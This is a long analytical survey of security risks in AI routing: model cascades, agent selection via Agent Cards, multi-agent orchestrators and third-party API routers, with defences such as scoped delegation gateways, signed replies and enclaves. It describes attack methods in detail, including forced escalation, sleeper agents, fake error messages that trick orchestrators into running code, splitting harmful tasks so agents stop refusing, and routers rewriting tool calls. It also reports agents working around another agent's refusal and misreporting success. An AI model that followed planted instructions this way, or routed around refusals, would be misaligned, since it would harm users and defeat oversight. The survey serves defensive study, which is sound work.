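Liu and colleagues don't say whether the check costs 10% of a call to the large model or to the small one. If they mean the small one, the saving is about 72% and the excess under attack is only 1%. The higher cost seems more realistic, because the check has to process the whole screenshot, which costs nearly as much as a full call to the small model.

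In principle, an attacker could force escalation with an image. In *Forced Deferral*, a separate team (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) put a 16-pixel patterned border around images and asked small vision models multiple-choice questions about them. On one set of questions, the average probability that a small Gemma model gave to its answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.49. On the click router's scale, the drop in the geometric mean is roughly from 0.95 to 0.76, which is below the router's lowest threshold.

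The attack might be weaker against an agent because a website owner controls only the page, not the edges of the screenshot, and because the agent's task is to click, not to answer multiple-choice questions. The owner also has little to gain from raising a stranger's bill, except to make automated visits expensive.

### A dangerous step that looks easy

An attacker who wants to hijack an agent may instead want a dangerous step to stay on the small model. Attacks on text cascades suggest this is possible. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) altered prompts to fool both the small model and the component that judges its answer at once. They report that this raised the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to produce forbidden content) by up to 81.4%. That is the highest figure from many configurations, so typical results will be lower.

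Liu and colleagues don't test this attack on their click router, so the rest of this analysis is inferred from its design. The router's difficulty score reflects how hard the target is to hit, which has little to do with how much harm the click can do. A web page can make a step look easy by placing a large, clearly labelled button on an empty background. The score is then low, and the router may skip the confidence check. If it does run the check, the small model will probably be confident because the button is easy to find.

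For this reason the router has a separate rule for risk, which it applies before it considers difficulty:

large model if risk > τ_risk, otherwise the normal choice

The risk flag comes from the guardrail that compares clicks with reference buttons. The rule should catch a big red "Delete All" button, which is easy to hit but looks dangerous. It would probably miss the bank's plain grey Confirm button in the invoice example, because that button passes the guardrail's image and text checks.

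The difficulty score and the risk flag also share one embedding model, which Liu and colleagues present as an advantage because it saves computing power. But sharing the model weakens security, because an attacker who finds a picture that it encodes incorrectly may be able to distort both the score and the flag at once.

If the rule flags a step, the large model handles it and the guardrail verifies the result. That may correct a missed click. It won't help against ScreenSwap, because the large model receives the same altered screenshot. If an instruction is planted on the screen, the large model can still read that too. Liu and colleagues don't explain how this verification would differ from the check that flagged the step. If it uses the same references, it will flag the step again whenever the large model chooses the same button, even if the user wants to delete the file, and a person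 will have to decide.

The rule also reduces the savings. On ScreenSpot-Pro the guardrail flagged 11.2% of correct clicks, and the projections don't include the resulting escalations. If it flagged clicks at that rate in practice, the share of steps on the large model would rise from 10% to about 20%, and the projected saving would fall to somewhat under 70%.

### Does the stronger model resist injection better?

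The risk rule assumes that the most capable model is also the safest. Zhang and colleagues' results support this for harmful requests, since GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of their prompts and Mixtral to 76%. But refusing a harmful request from a user is a different skill from ignoring an instruction planted on a web page. A planted instruction to forward an email may look harmless, so the model has to detect that it didn't come from the user.

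The results for computer-use agents are less encouraging. Liao and colleagues tested successive Claude models and found that greater skill can raise the attack success rate until a model also gets better at recognising attacks. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 likewise completed more of the planted tasks than GPT-4o on most sites. If the router escalates a step that a small model would have failed to carry out, it gives the attacker a more capable agent.

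These studies compare models from different generations, not the small and large models a router would choose between. None of them tests whether sending a step to the larger model makes a hijack less likely, so how much the escalation rule helps against injection is unknown.

Which model is "strongest" also depends on the test. Liu and colleagues rank models mainly by how accurately they click. Their router would send a risky click to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rather than GPT-4o, because GPT-4o scores so poorly on ScreenSpot-Pro. This ranking does not measure how either model reacts to a planted instruction.

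An operator could instead test every model in the pool with planted instructions and send risky steps to the model that follows them least often. The operator could identify risky steps from a fixed list of task types, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends, so that the page's appearance doesn't affect the choice. Every step of paying the roofer's invoice would then go to the most resistant model, even if the Confirm button is easy to click.

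## How can a malicious agent be given the task?

Choosing a resistant model for each step doesn't help if the whole task has gone to an attacker's agent. In many systems, the agent router relies on descriptions written by the agents' providers, so an attacker can manipulate it in much the same way as a tool selector that reads tool documents.

### Agents that advertise themselves

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 as an open standard for agents that call one another. A provider publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its website that gives the agent's name, a description and a list of skills in ordinary language. According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), the orchestrator fetches the candidate agents' cards and puts their text into its model's context. The model then decides which agent to call, and no human reviews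 the cards.

An attacker can therefore influence the choice before the orchestrator has any contact with the attacker's agent. The card may contain instructions to the orchestrator, exaggerated claims, or skills the agent doesn't have. The attacker can publish a card by registering a domain. Breaking into an established provider's website and replacing its card is harder, but the false card then benefits from any trust the provider has earned.

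Providers can sign their cards cryptographically. A valid signature proves who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the card's claims are true.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card belongs to a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, whose marketing text includes the claim that it "should be the top recommendation" for such tools. This could be pushy advertising rather than an attack, and the annotators judged only the text, not what the agents do. The survey suggests that public agents are still few and that blatant manipulation is rare, but it doesn't measure how well manipulation would work.

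Other trials suggest that small changes to an agent's name or description may be enough to get it chosen. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that two models chose the agent with the shorter name 96.7% of the time, the one with the more positive description about 98% of the time, and the one with the longer description 89.6% of the time. One of the models was GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so current models may be less easily influenced.

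An operator can have a separate model screen the cards first. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and wrongly flagged 14 of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards, which would make it useless for automatic admission. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also wrote 260 adversarial cards, of which nine screening models each detected between 25.8% and 92.3%. A card can also contain instructions aimed at the screening model, so the researchers give it no tools or memory, and a hijacked screener can do nothing worse than return a wrong verdict.

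### What does the chosen agent receive?

In the invoice example, the selected agent receives the request to pay the roofer, and probably the invoice itself. It may also receive tools and access to the user's logged-in sessions. Even without logins, a malicious agent receives any background information the orchestrator sends. Its reply then enters the orchestrator's context and can influence later steps. The agent may also do the job properly, which gives the user no reason to suspect it.

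An attacker can benefit from bad routing without running an agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system with six agents and found that planted instructions caused the orchestrator to send work to an unsuitable agent in 32% of attempts. For example, a task subject to compliance rules might go to a coding agent that lacks the necessary safeguards.

### Routing by measured performance

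Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, presented a router that never reads descriptions at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They call it ANTAP, for Automatic Non-Textual Agent Picker. Before it admits an agent, ANTAP tests the agent on a set of trusted benchmark queries. The agent scores +1 on a query if it answers correctly and makes no unauthorised tool call, and −1 otherwise. ANTAP then computes a set of weights for every agent:

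W* = Y(QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹Q

Each row of Q is the embedding of one benchmark query, and each row of Y is one agent's record of +1s and −1s. I is the identity matrix. The regularisation λ keeps the weights small, so that they don't follow individual test results too closely. When a request with embedding z arrives, ANTAP computes the agents' scores and gives the task to the agent with the highest:

s = W*z

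For a small example, let embeddings have only two dimensions, one for arithmetic and one for law. The benchmark has one query along each axis, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is 1. Q is then the identity matrix, QQᵀ + λI is twice the identity, and the weights are half of each agent's record. Agent A gets the arithmetic query right and the law query wrong, so its record is (+1, −1) and its weights are (0.5, −0.5). Agent B has the opposite record and the weights (−0.5, 0.5). A request at (0.9, 0.1), which is mostly arithmetic, gives:

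A: 0.5 · 0.9 − 0.5 · 0.1 = +0.4

B: −0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = −0.4

A gets the task, whatever B's description claims.

The real embeddings have 768 dimensions. Most tests use a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Routing a request took about 27 milliseconds, compared with 428 milliseconds for a router that reads descriptions.

Alsheich and colleagues compared ANTAP with two other routers. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, a language model reads the agents' descriptions and picks an agent. EmbedLLM compares learned embeddings of requests and agents. The table gives attack success rates.

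| Test | ANTAP | EmbedLLM | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an agent's description, MMLU | 0.2% | 5.8% | 75.3% |
| Instruction in an agent's description, BIG-Bench Hard | 0.4% | 0.9% | 67.3% |
| Agent with a hidden trigger, five variants | 0.3–2.4% | 12.2–21.3% | 73.2–78.8% |
| Harmful requests from AgentHarm | 54.6% | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| The same requests with optimised extra tokens | 55–63% | Over 86% with three or more tokens | Not given |

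In the first three rows, an attack succeeds if the router picks the malicious agent. The last two rows involve no malicious agent. Every request in those rows is harmful, and an attack succeeds if the request reaches an agent that complies.

The extra tokens in the last row are an adaptive attack on the embedding, designed to push a request towards a compliant agent. They changed ANTAP's rate by at most about eight percentage points, but more than half of the harmful requests had already reached a compliant agent without them, so this stability doesn't make ANTAP safe. ANTAP had only 32 examples to learn from in this test. The rates for the unaltered requests are higher in the paper's text than in its results table (64.8%, 69.9% and 94.3%), although the order of the three routers is the same.

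The gap between ANTAP and AutoGen in the first two rows is probably larger than it would be in practice. The AutoGen router ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and the planted instruction was crude, so a stronger model might well have ignored it. ANTAP's decision was also easy, because the malicious agent always gave wrong answers and Alsheich and colleagues set its record to −1 throughout. The test confirms that descriptions can't affect ANTAP, which is true by design, but it doesn't cover a malicious agent that works, which is what a real attacker would offer.

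### A clean benchmark and a known trigger

With ANTAP, the operator has to trust the benchmark instead of the descriptions, and Alsheich and colleagues assume nobody tampers with it. Suppose an attacker changes B's failure on the arithmetic query in the small example to a success. B's record becomes (+1, +1) and its weights (0.5, 0.5). Its score for the request at (0.9, 0.1) is then 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, which beats A's 0.4. One false entry matters much less among 1,000, but an attacker who can change one entry can probably change many. If the benchmark uses public questions such as MMLU's, a provider could even train its agent on the answers and get a misleading record without altering the benchmark.

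A sleeper agent behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in a request. The results for these agents also depend on the calibration queries containing that phrase. In the main test, half of them did, so the agent misbehaved while ANTAP was testing it and scored −1. An operator usually has no way of knowing which phrase an attacker has chosen.

Alsheich and colleagues therefore repeated the calibration without any triggered queries. ANTAP still picked the sleeper agent for only 0.6% to 4.6% of the triggered requests. They attribute this to the agent's poor performance on ordinary questions, which let ANTAP avoid it without detecting the trigger. The agent was based on Llama 2 7B and answered about 33% of these questions correctly, compared with about 71% for the best benign agent.

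A capable sleeper agent would pass every query in calibration, like B with its falsified record of (+1, +1), and ANTAP would send it more work. None of the tests includes such an agent. A provider could also pass calibration honestly and later replace the model on its server. Secret retests would catch some replacements, though probably not one that misbehaves only in response to a rare phrase.

The benchmark must also resemble the work the agent will do. Multiple-choice questions can show that an agent knows some law, but they are weak evidence of whether it's safe to give that agent access to a bank account.

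### How does a false error report redirect the orchestrator?

ANTAP keeps providers' text out of the first choice of agent, but once work has begun, the orchestrator uses the agents' reports to choose which agent to call next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attack this later choice in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. Every agent in their tests is honest.

In the simplest case, the user asks the system to show the contents of a file, and the orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent. The file contains a fake error message, according to which the file can be opened only by running it as a program. The file agent passes this message back. The orchestrator treats it as a genuine report on the task and tells another agent to run the file, which contains the attacker's code. The file agent has become a confused deputy, because the attacker's request reaches the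 orchestrator as a trusted agent's report.

The attack works because a useful orchestrator has to respond to errors. If it settled its whole plan before any agent opened the file, the false message couldn't redirect it, but the orchestrator also couldn't recover from a real error.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). When the attack began on a web page, the attacker's code ran in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. (For AutoGen, simple averages of the per-model figures would be higher, at 67% to 77%.) Three older injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of trials. An image of the page with no machine-readable text still worked in about a third of trials with AutoGen. Success depended heavily on the set-up, and with a local file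 the attack on MetaGPT worked in only 3% of trials.

A model's own refusals may do little to protect the system. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but in the hijacked systems it ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish the attack from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents, but it is still indirect prompt injection in the broad sense. The low success rates of the older injection texts suggest more strongly that those texts were poorly suited to these systems than that the systems resist injection.

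Some runs also failed in ways nobody had planned. In several, the coding agent recognised the code as harmful and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In another, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote its own, and a third agent ran it. One agent's refusal protects the user only if the orchestrator stops in response, and these orchestrators tended to try to work around it.

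More recent success rates are lower but still substantial. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that, in the six-agent system, instructions passed in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time. It rates the second kind as more damaging because one compromised agent can then corrupt the whole system.

### Commands from a fellow agent

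An agent that receives a command from another agent can't easily tell whether the command began with the user or on a stranger's web page. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models treat such commands with less suspicion. They gave 18 models, current in July 2025, instructions to install malware in three different ways:

- In the first test, the instructions came directly in the user's prompt, and 94.4% of the models (17 of 18) carried them out.
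- In the second, the agent found them in a poisoned document while it was working on an ordinary request, and 83.3% of the models (15) complied.
- In the third, one agent retrieved the instructions from a poisoned source and passed them to a second agent with access to a terminal. All 18 models complied.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy. The three models that resisted the poisoned document ran the same commands when another agent sent them, which supports this conclusion. But many models failed all three tests, so only a few provide evidence of extra trust in agents. The system prompt also differed between scenarios, so the sender wasn't the only thing that changed. The percentages are shares of models, not attempts, so they don't show how often any one model would comply.

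Relaying a command would help an attacker even if models trusted all senders equally, because the second agent receives a short technical instruction without the strange document it came from. That document might have revealed the attack.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful task

An orchestrator can remove the warning signs even when nobody attacks its messages. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 tasks for computer-use agents in which the user's instruction is always harmless. In 159 of the tasks, the danger is in the environment, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the work itself does harm, for instance when the agent forwards a document that contains passwords. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent did something harmful in at least one of three runs.

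Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a rate of 73.0% working alone and 92.7% in CoAct-1, a multi-agent system in which GPT-5 split each task into subtasks and Claude operated the screen. With Claude in both roles, the rate calculated from the results by category was 90.7%, so the switch to GPT-5 explains little of the rise.

Ding and colleagues argue that splitting a task hides its purpose. When Claude works alone and refuses, it nearly always does so at the first step, when it can see the whole request and the screen. As an operator in CoAct-1, it may receive only an instruction to type a username. In one task, Claude working alone recognised an email as phishing and refused to run the attached script. When it received the same job as a series of subtasks, it downloaded and ran the script.

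They tested this explanation on 43 tasks that Claude had refused when alone but that CoAct-1 had carried out in every run. Claude again worked alone, but received the orchestrator's full list of subtasks instead of the user's request. The attack success rate rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. In a further test, Claude first reconstructed the user's request from the subtasks and then received that reconstruction as its instruction, and the rate was 86.1%.

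This is good evidence that the wording matters, because the same model worked alone each time. The effect across all 300 tasks would be smaller, since Ding and colleagues picked the 43 on which the two systems had disagreed. Part of the overall rise may also come from CoAct-1's higher step limit, since an agent with more steps can finish more harmful tasks. Claude had at most 15 steps when alone, whereas CoAct-1 had up to five rounds of five steps.

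The size of the subtasks affects the orchestrator too. In a test on 80 tasks, it refused 5 when each subtask was limited to two steps, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole task at once. Writing out a complete plan apparently makes the danger easier to recognise. The operator refused only one or two tasks in any setting.

A cautious orchestrator can make up for some of a careless operator's failings. UI-TARS, a small open model that never refuses, had a rate of 95.0% alone and 83.3% with Claude as its orchestrator (both figures calculated from the results by category). This result, from Ding and colleagues, counts against their claim that the loss of safety is a fundamental flaw of multi-agent systems. The orchestrator could also send the user's original request with each subtask, but this would help only partly, because Claude still did something harmful in 73% of the tasks when it had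 the full request.

### Delegation that only narrows authority

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, starts from the assumption that some agent in the chain will be compromised, and tries to limit what it can do. In his design, published in August 2026, a gateway outside the models holds a signed record of what each agent may do, and checks every tool call against it. An agent's scope has four parts:

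S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope that the second agent's role allows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent gets only those permissions that appear in both scopes, and it inherits every prohibition from either one.

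In the invoice example, the orchestrator is allowed to read the user's mail and pay from the user's bank account. It asks a mail agent, which is only allowed to read mail, to find the invoice. Suppose a line planted in the invoice causes the mail agent to call a payment agent. The payment agent's role includes access to the bank account, but the mail agent's scope doesn't, so the combined scope doesn't either, and the gateway blocks the payment. This keeps the payment agent from becoming a confused deputy, much as capabilities protect the billing file in Hardy's example.

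The gateway also gives each session a damage budget. The operator assigns every resource a number for how much damage its misuse could do, and what one agent uses up is no longer available to the agents after it. Muruaga proves that

BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)

where pᵢ is the agent at position i in the chain and BR_max is the set of resources it can still affect within its scope and the remaining budget. The proof is short, since an intersection can't add resources and a budget that is only spent can't grow. The two sets may be equal, however. If an operator gives every agent a broad role, the guarantee holds but nothing becomes narrower.

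Muruaga tested 99 delegation chains with two to eight hops, and the gateway made the expected decision in all of them. This result shows that the code follows the rules, but not that operators will write good rules. He also ran the gateway on public benchmarks of attacks on tool-using agents. In the AgentDojo tests, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the results don't depend on whether a model would have followed the injected instructions.

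| Attack | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Data or money sent to an attacker, AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |

Most of this protection comes from two other rules, so the benchmark results provide little evidence about narrowing itself. One rule is the list of forbidden pairs of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. This list has to be complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair, data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The other rule checks each action against the task description that the user's side declares at the start.

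The gateway also blocks some legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points with strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve certain actions.

Most of the remaining direct-harm attacks consist of one action that the agent has permission to take. The gateway checks the type of an action and the resource it uses, but not details such as whether an account number is right. A declared task of paying the roofer has to allow reading the mail and sending money, so the gateway would allow a payment to a false account number on the invoice. It would probably allow many OS-Blind tasks too, because the user has asked for the login or download that causes the harm. The gateway also starts afresh with each session, so an agent could read a secret in one session and send it out in the next. Muruaga designed the adaptive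 attacks himself and has no data from real deployments.

The gateway has a more basic limit with agents that other companies host, such as those with public Agent Cards. It can refuse their requests for the user's mail or bank, but it can't control what happens on their servers. If the agent router gives the roofer's invoice to a malicious agent, that agent can copy the invoice without making a tool call. The orchestrator can only prevent this by leaving out whatever the agent doesn't need, such as by sending the amount and due date but not the user's address.

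## What can an API router do to the traffic it carries?

Every model call passes through the API router, which can copy or change both the calls and the model's replies. An orchestrator therefore can't withhold much from the router, although it can withhold details such as the user's address from another company's agent.

Developers use API routers because a single key gives access to many providers, the router can switch providers when one fails, and resellers offer lower prices or access from places where a provider restricts it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on the routing service OpenRouter. A custom endpoint makes sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users supply their own key or endpoint.

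### Two encrypted connections

TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, encrypts a connection between two endpoints. When a developer sets a router's address as the destination for model requests, the router becomes one of those endpoints. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router decrypts the request, checks the customer's credential and picks one of its own accounts with a provider. The router then attaches that account's key and sends the request on over a second TLS connection. Both connections are encrypted, but the router holds the whole exchange in plain text.

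An API router can read and change the traffic it carries without breaking TLS or forging a certificate, because the client chose it as the server. An attacker on a public wireless network would have to do one or the other. A certificate check only confirms that the client has reached the intended router.

The router receives whatever a screenshot shows, such as a balance or a verification code, and any password the model outputs for the application to type. The bank's login cookie stays in the browser, which connects to the bank directly, so the router doesn't receive it.

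### Why doesn't checking the model's input help?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore planted instructions, and some also filter the prompt. These protections work before or while the model writes its reply. A router can wait for an honest model to produce a harmless reply and then change it. Luo and colleagues divide a reply into two parts:

r = (x, c)

Here x is the text a person reads and c is the part the application carries out, such as a tool call. The router replaces c with c′, which has the same format. The attack succeeds when

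exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r)

The application does something different, but everything the user might inspect afterwards looks much the same. The application can't tell c′ from c because nothing ties the reply to the model that wrote it.

Luo and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On ASB, a benchmark for agents that use tools, rewriting the model's reply redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for injecting instructions into the prompt. They acknowledge that the two attacks aren't directly comparable, because an injection works only if the model follows it, while a rewrite changes the reply directly.

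They also had a router insert security flaws into bug fixes for Django, a popular web framework. The patched code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of 60 runs, up from 10.5% without the attack. It passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs, not far below the roughly 60% without the attack, so a developer relying on those tests would have little reason to suspect tampering.

To hide the change, a router can ask the same model to rewrite the explanation around it. Luo and colleagues argue that this makes tampering undetectable after the fact, but in their own results a statistical test flagged 54.2% of these rewritten runs at a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest ones. By the time the test flags a run, the agent has already acted.

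### What did 428 routers do?

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for this behaviour in real services. (They are not the team behind the click router.) They bought access to 28 paid routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Their threat model assumes an honest provider and a router that can read and change everything. It has two main attacks:

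- In payload injection, the router changes a tool call on its way back to the client. One variant swaps the name of a software package for that of a malicious package. Another, conditional delivery, attacks only when a trigger occurs.
- In secret exfiltration, the router copies passwords or keys and changes nothing, so the client has nothing to detect.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that works through the paper's full text, describes how the researchers tested the routers. They opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that involved shell commands, package installation and file changes. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting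 code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers in the second row are among the eight in the first. One behaved normally for 50 requests before it attacked. The other attacked only sessions that ran without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested these routers with a few harmless requests would have missed both attacks, and the researchers may have missed other malicious routers whose triggers they didn't set off.

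Later papers differ on how many routers misused credentials. Luo and colleagues report 17, while Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 18 in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*. The original study found 17 routers that misused the cloud credentials and one that misused the wallet, which held less than $50, so the figure of 18 is evidently the sum. More routers may have stolen secrets, because the test detected a theft only if somebody later used the secret.

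The sample provides little evidence on whether paid routers are safer. One in 28 is 3.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%, which includes the 2% for free routers. No paid router misused a cloud credential, but if paid routers did so as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would include no such router about 30% of the time.

The 2% rate of code injection can't be generalized to all API routers, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free routers. The researchers didn't test OpenRouter, cloud companies' gateways or routers that businesses run for themselves. They also counted routers rather than users, so the results don't show what share of traffic is at risk. The study does show that the attack happens in practice and that some operators work to hide it.

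### Do agents carry out the changed commands?

The researchers also built their own malicious router and sent 1,000 requests per attack through each of four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. None of the programs checked whether the router had changed the model's reply. The changed tool call arrived in valid form 100% of the time for ordinary injection and 99.6% for swapped packages. These rates don't measure how often the action was carried out, because a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped it.

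Fu and colleagues tested 400 malicious injections on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. In the crudest version, the router replaced the model's whole reply with a malicious tool call. In subtler versions, it added a malicious tool call to the genuine reply, or rewrote the explanation to match the new action. Without additional defences, the defence success rate was 0% for every agent at every level of subtlety.

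### Honest routers that attackers compromise

A router can put its customers at risk even if its operator is honest. Liu and colleagues showed this with two decoy experiments. In the first, they leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Others used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of OpenAI's Codex coding agent. It wasn't always clear from the logs whether a router operator or somebody else had used the key.

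In the second, they set up poorly secured decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses, and other people's services began to send traffic through them. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and received 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a command altered by the router would probably have run immediately.

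The users of those sessions had little chance of knowing where their traffic went. A developer may buy access from a reseller, who buys from an aggregator, who uses another router. The developer chooses only the reseller, and a single compromised router in the chain can change a reply without the other routers detecting it.

An attacker can also compromise the router's software before anyone installs it. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source router that companies can run themselves. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that someone published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python package index PyPI on March 24, 2026. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Their code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an unofficial domain that resembled LiteLLM's.

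The file in version 1.82.8 was especially intrusive because it ran whenever Python did, as Coopersmith (2026) noted the same day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. It could therefore steal secrets from a machine even if nobody used that machine as a router. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service and users of its official Docker image were not affected. In a later update, LiteLLM said it had found no signs of compromise in the previous 20 versions.

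Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the LiteLLM incident to dependency confusion, in which an attacker tricks an installer into fetching the wrong package. The LiteLLM project instead suspects that attackers stole its publishing credentials through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner in its release process. Liu and colleagues treat the case as an example of payload injection at scale, because code inside a router could rewrite every tool call. But LiteLLM describes a program that stole credentials and doesn't report any altered tool calls.

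A router run by an honest operator can still leak keys if it has a flaw. In August 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that any user with a valid login could make the router send its own provider keys to an address the user chose. This made the router a confused deputy, since the user had no right to those keys. LiteLLM had released fixes earlier that month.

A router's design can itself expose users' prompts. Model providers save time by caching parts of recent prompts, and they keep each customer organisation's cache separate. *CacheProbe* (2026) found that OpenRouter undid this separation by sending many customers' requests under its own shared credentials. Any OpenRouter user could then probe for other users' prompts and perhaps reconstruct them. The problem disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

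### What can local checks catch?

A user's own machine can inspect each tool call before running it. Liu and colleagues tested two such checks on command samples that their own scripts had generated:

| Check | Changed command | Swapped package | Triggered attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate: permits only listed domains and packages | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
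| Anomaly screening: looks for suspicious features | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |

The policy gate's perfect scores don't hold against an adaptive attacker. When the researchers placed the malicious code on a permitted domain, or in a local script that a harmless-looking command later ran, it got past the gate every time. Anomaly screening would raise about seven false alarms in a session of 100 harmless calls. When its false alarm rate was limited to 1%, it caught only 43.5% of the changed commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

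Fu and colleagues tested two similar measures: a list of permitted actions and a review by a language model. These helped in some settings but didn't fully prevent the attack. A local check has no copy of the original reply to compare with the command it receives. It can judge whether the command looks dangerous, but a developer may well want to install a new package or delete a folder.

Liu and colleagues also propose a log that records every request and reply. After an incident, the log helps establish which sessions and credentials were exposed, but it does not prevent attacks.

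### Signed replies

If the provider signed its replies, the client could detect any change to them. Luo and colleagues built such a system, sign-c. A gateway on the provider's side signs this record for each reply:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here, s identifies the session, t the turn, q the request and c the tool calls in the reply. H is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if its input changes. Honest routers often reorder fields or alter spacing, so κ first reduces the data to the parts that affect execution. A shim, a small program on the user's machine, computes the same record from what it has received and lets the agent act only if the records match and the signature is valid.

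A router could remove the signature, so the shim needs an advance record that the provider signs its replies and which key it uses. The shim can get this information directly from the provider, or its developer can build it in. If the signature is missing, the shim blocks the action. In tests, sign-c rejected every changed reply, raised no false alarms and added 0.0167% to the response time.

Including the request in the signature matters a great deal for an assistant that pays invoices. A router could change the account number in an invoice before the model reads it. The model's reply would then contain an instruction to type the false number, and the provider's signature on that reply would be valid. Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler signature that covers the model's name, the tool call and a random number from the client. As described, it wouldn't catch this attack because it doesn't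 cover the request.

A signature doesn't stop a router from copying secrets, so sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the message body. Checking the signature also won't reveal whether the model was following an instruction planted on a web page, since the provider would sign that reply too. Sign-c leaves the reply's ordinary text unsigned, so without the encryption layer a router could still change what the user reads.

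The biggest obstacle is that providers have to take part. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and Luo and colleagues found none in May. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised on October 2, still describes provider signatures as something users are waiting for. Phala, which runs an AI gateway in secure hardware, issues signed receipts with fingerprints of the request and the response. But the gateway signs these, so they can't prove what an ordinary provider sent to the gateway.

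### A router that can't read the traffic

Xie and colleagues' system, AEGIS, doesn't need the provider's help. It puts the part of the router that handles plain text inside an enclave, an area of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. The steps are:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code. The client, or someone the client trusts, reviews it, builds it and records the fingerprint of the result.
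2. At the start of each session, the enclave's hardware signs a statement of which code is running. A small program on the client's machine compares this with the recorded fingerprint.
3. Only if they match does the client send its request, over a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, and returns the reply unchanged.

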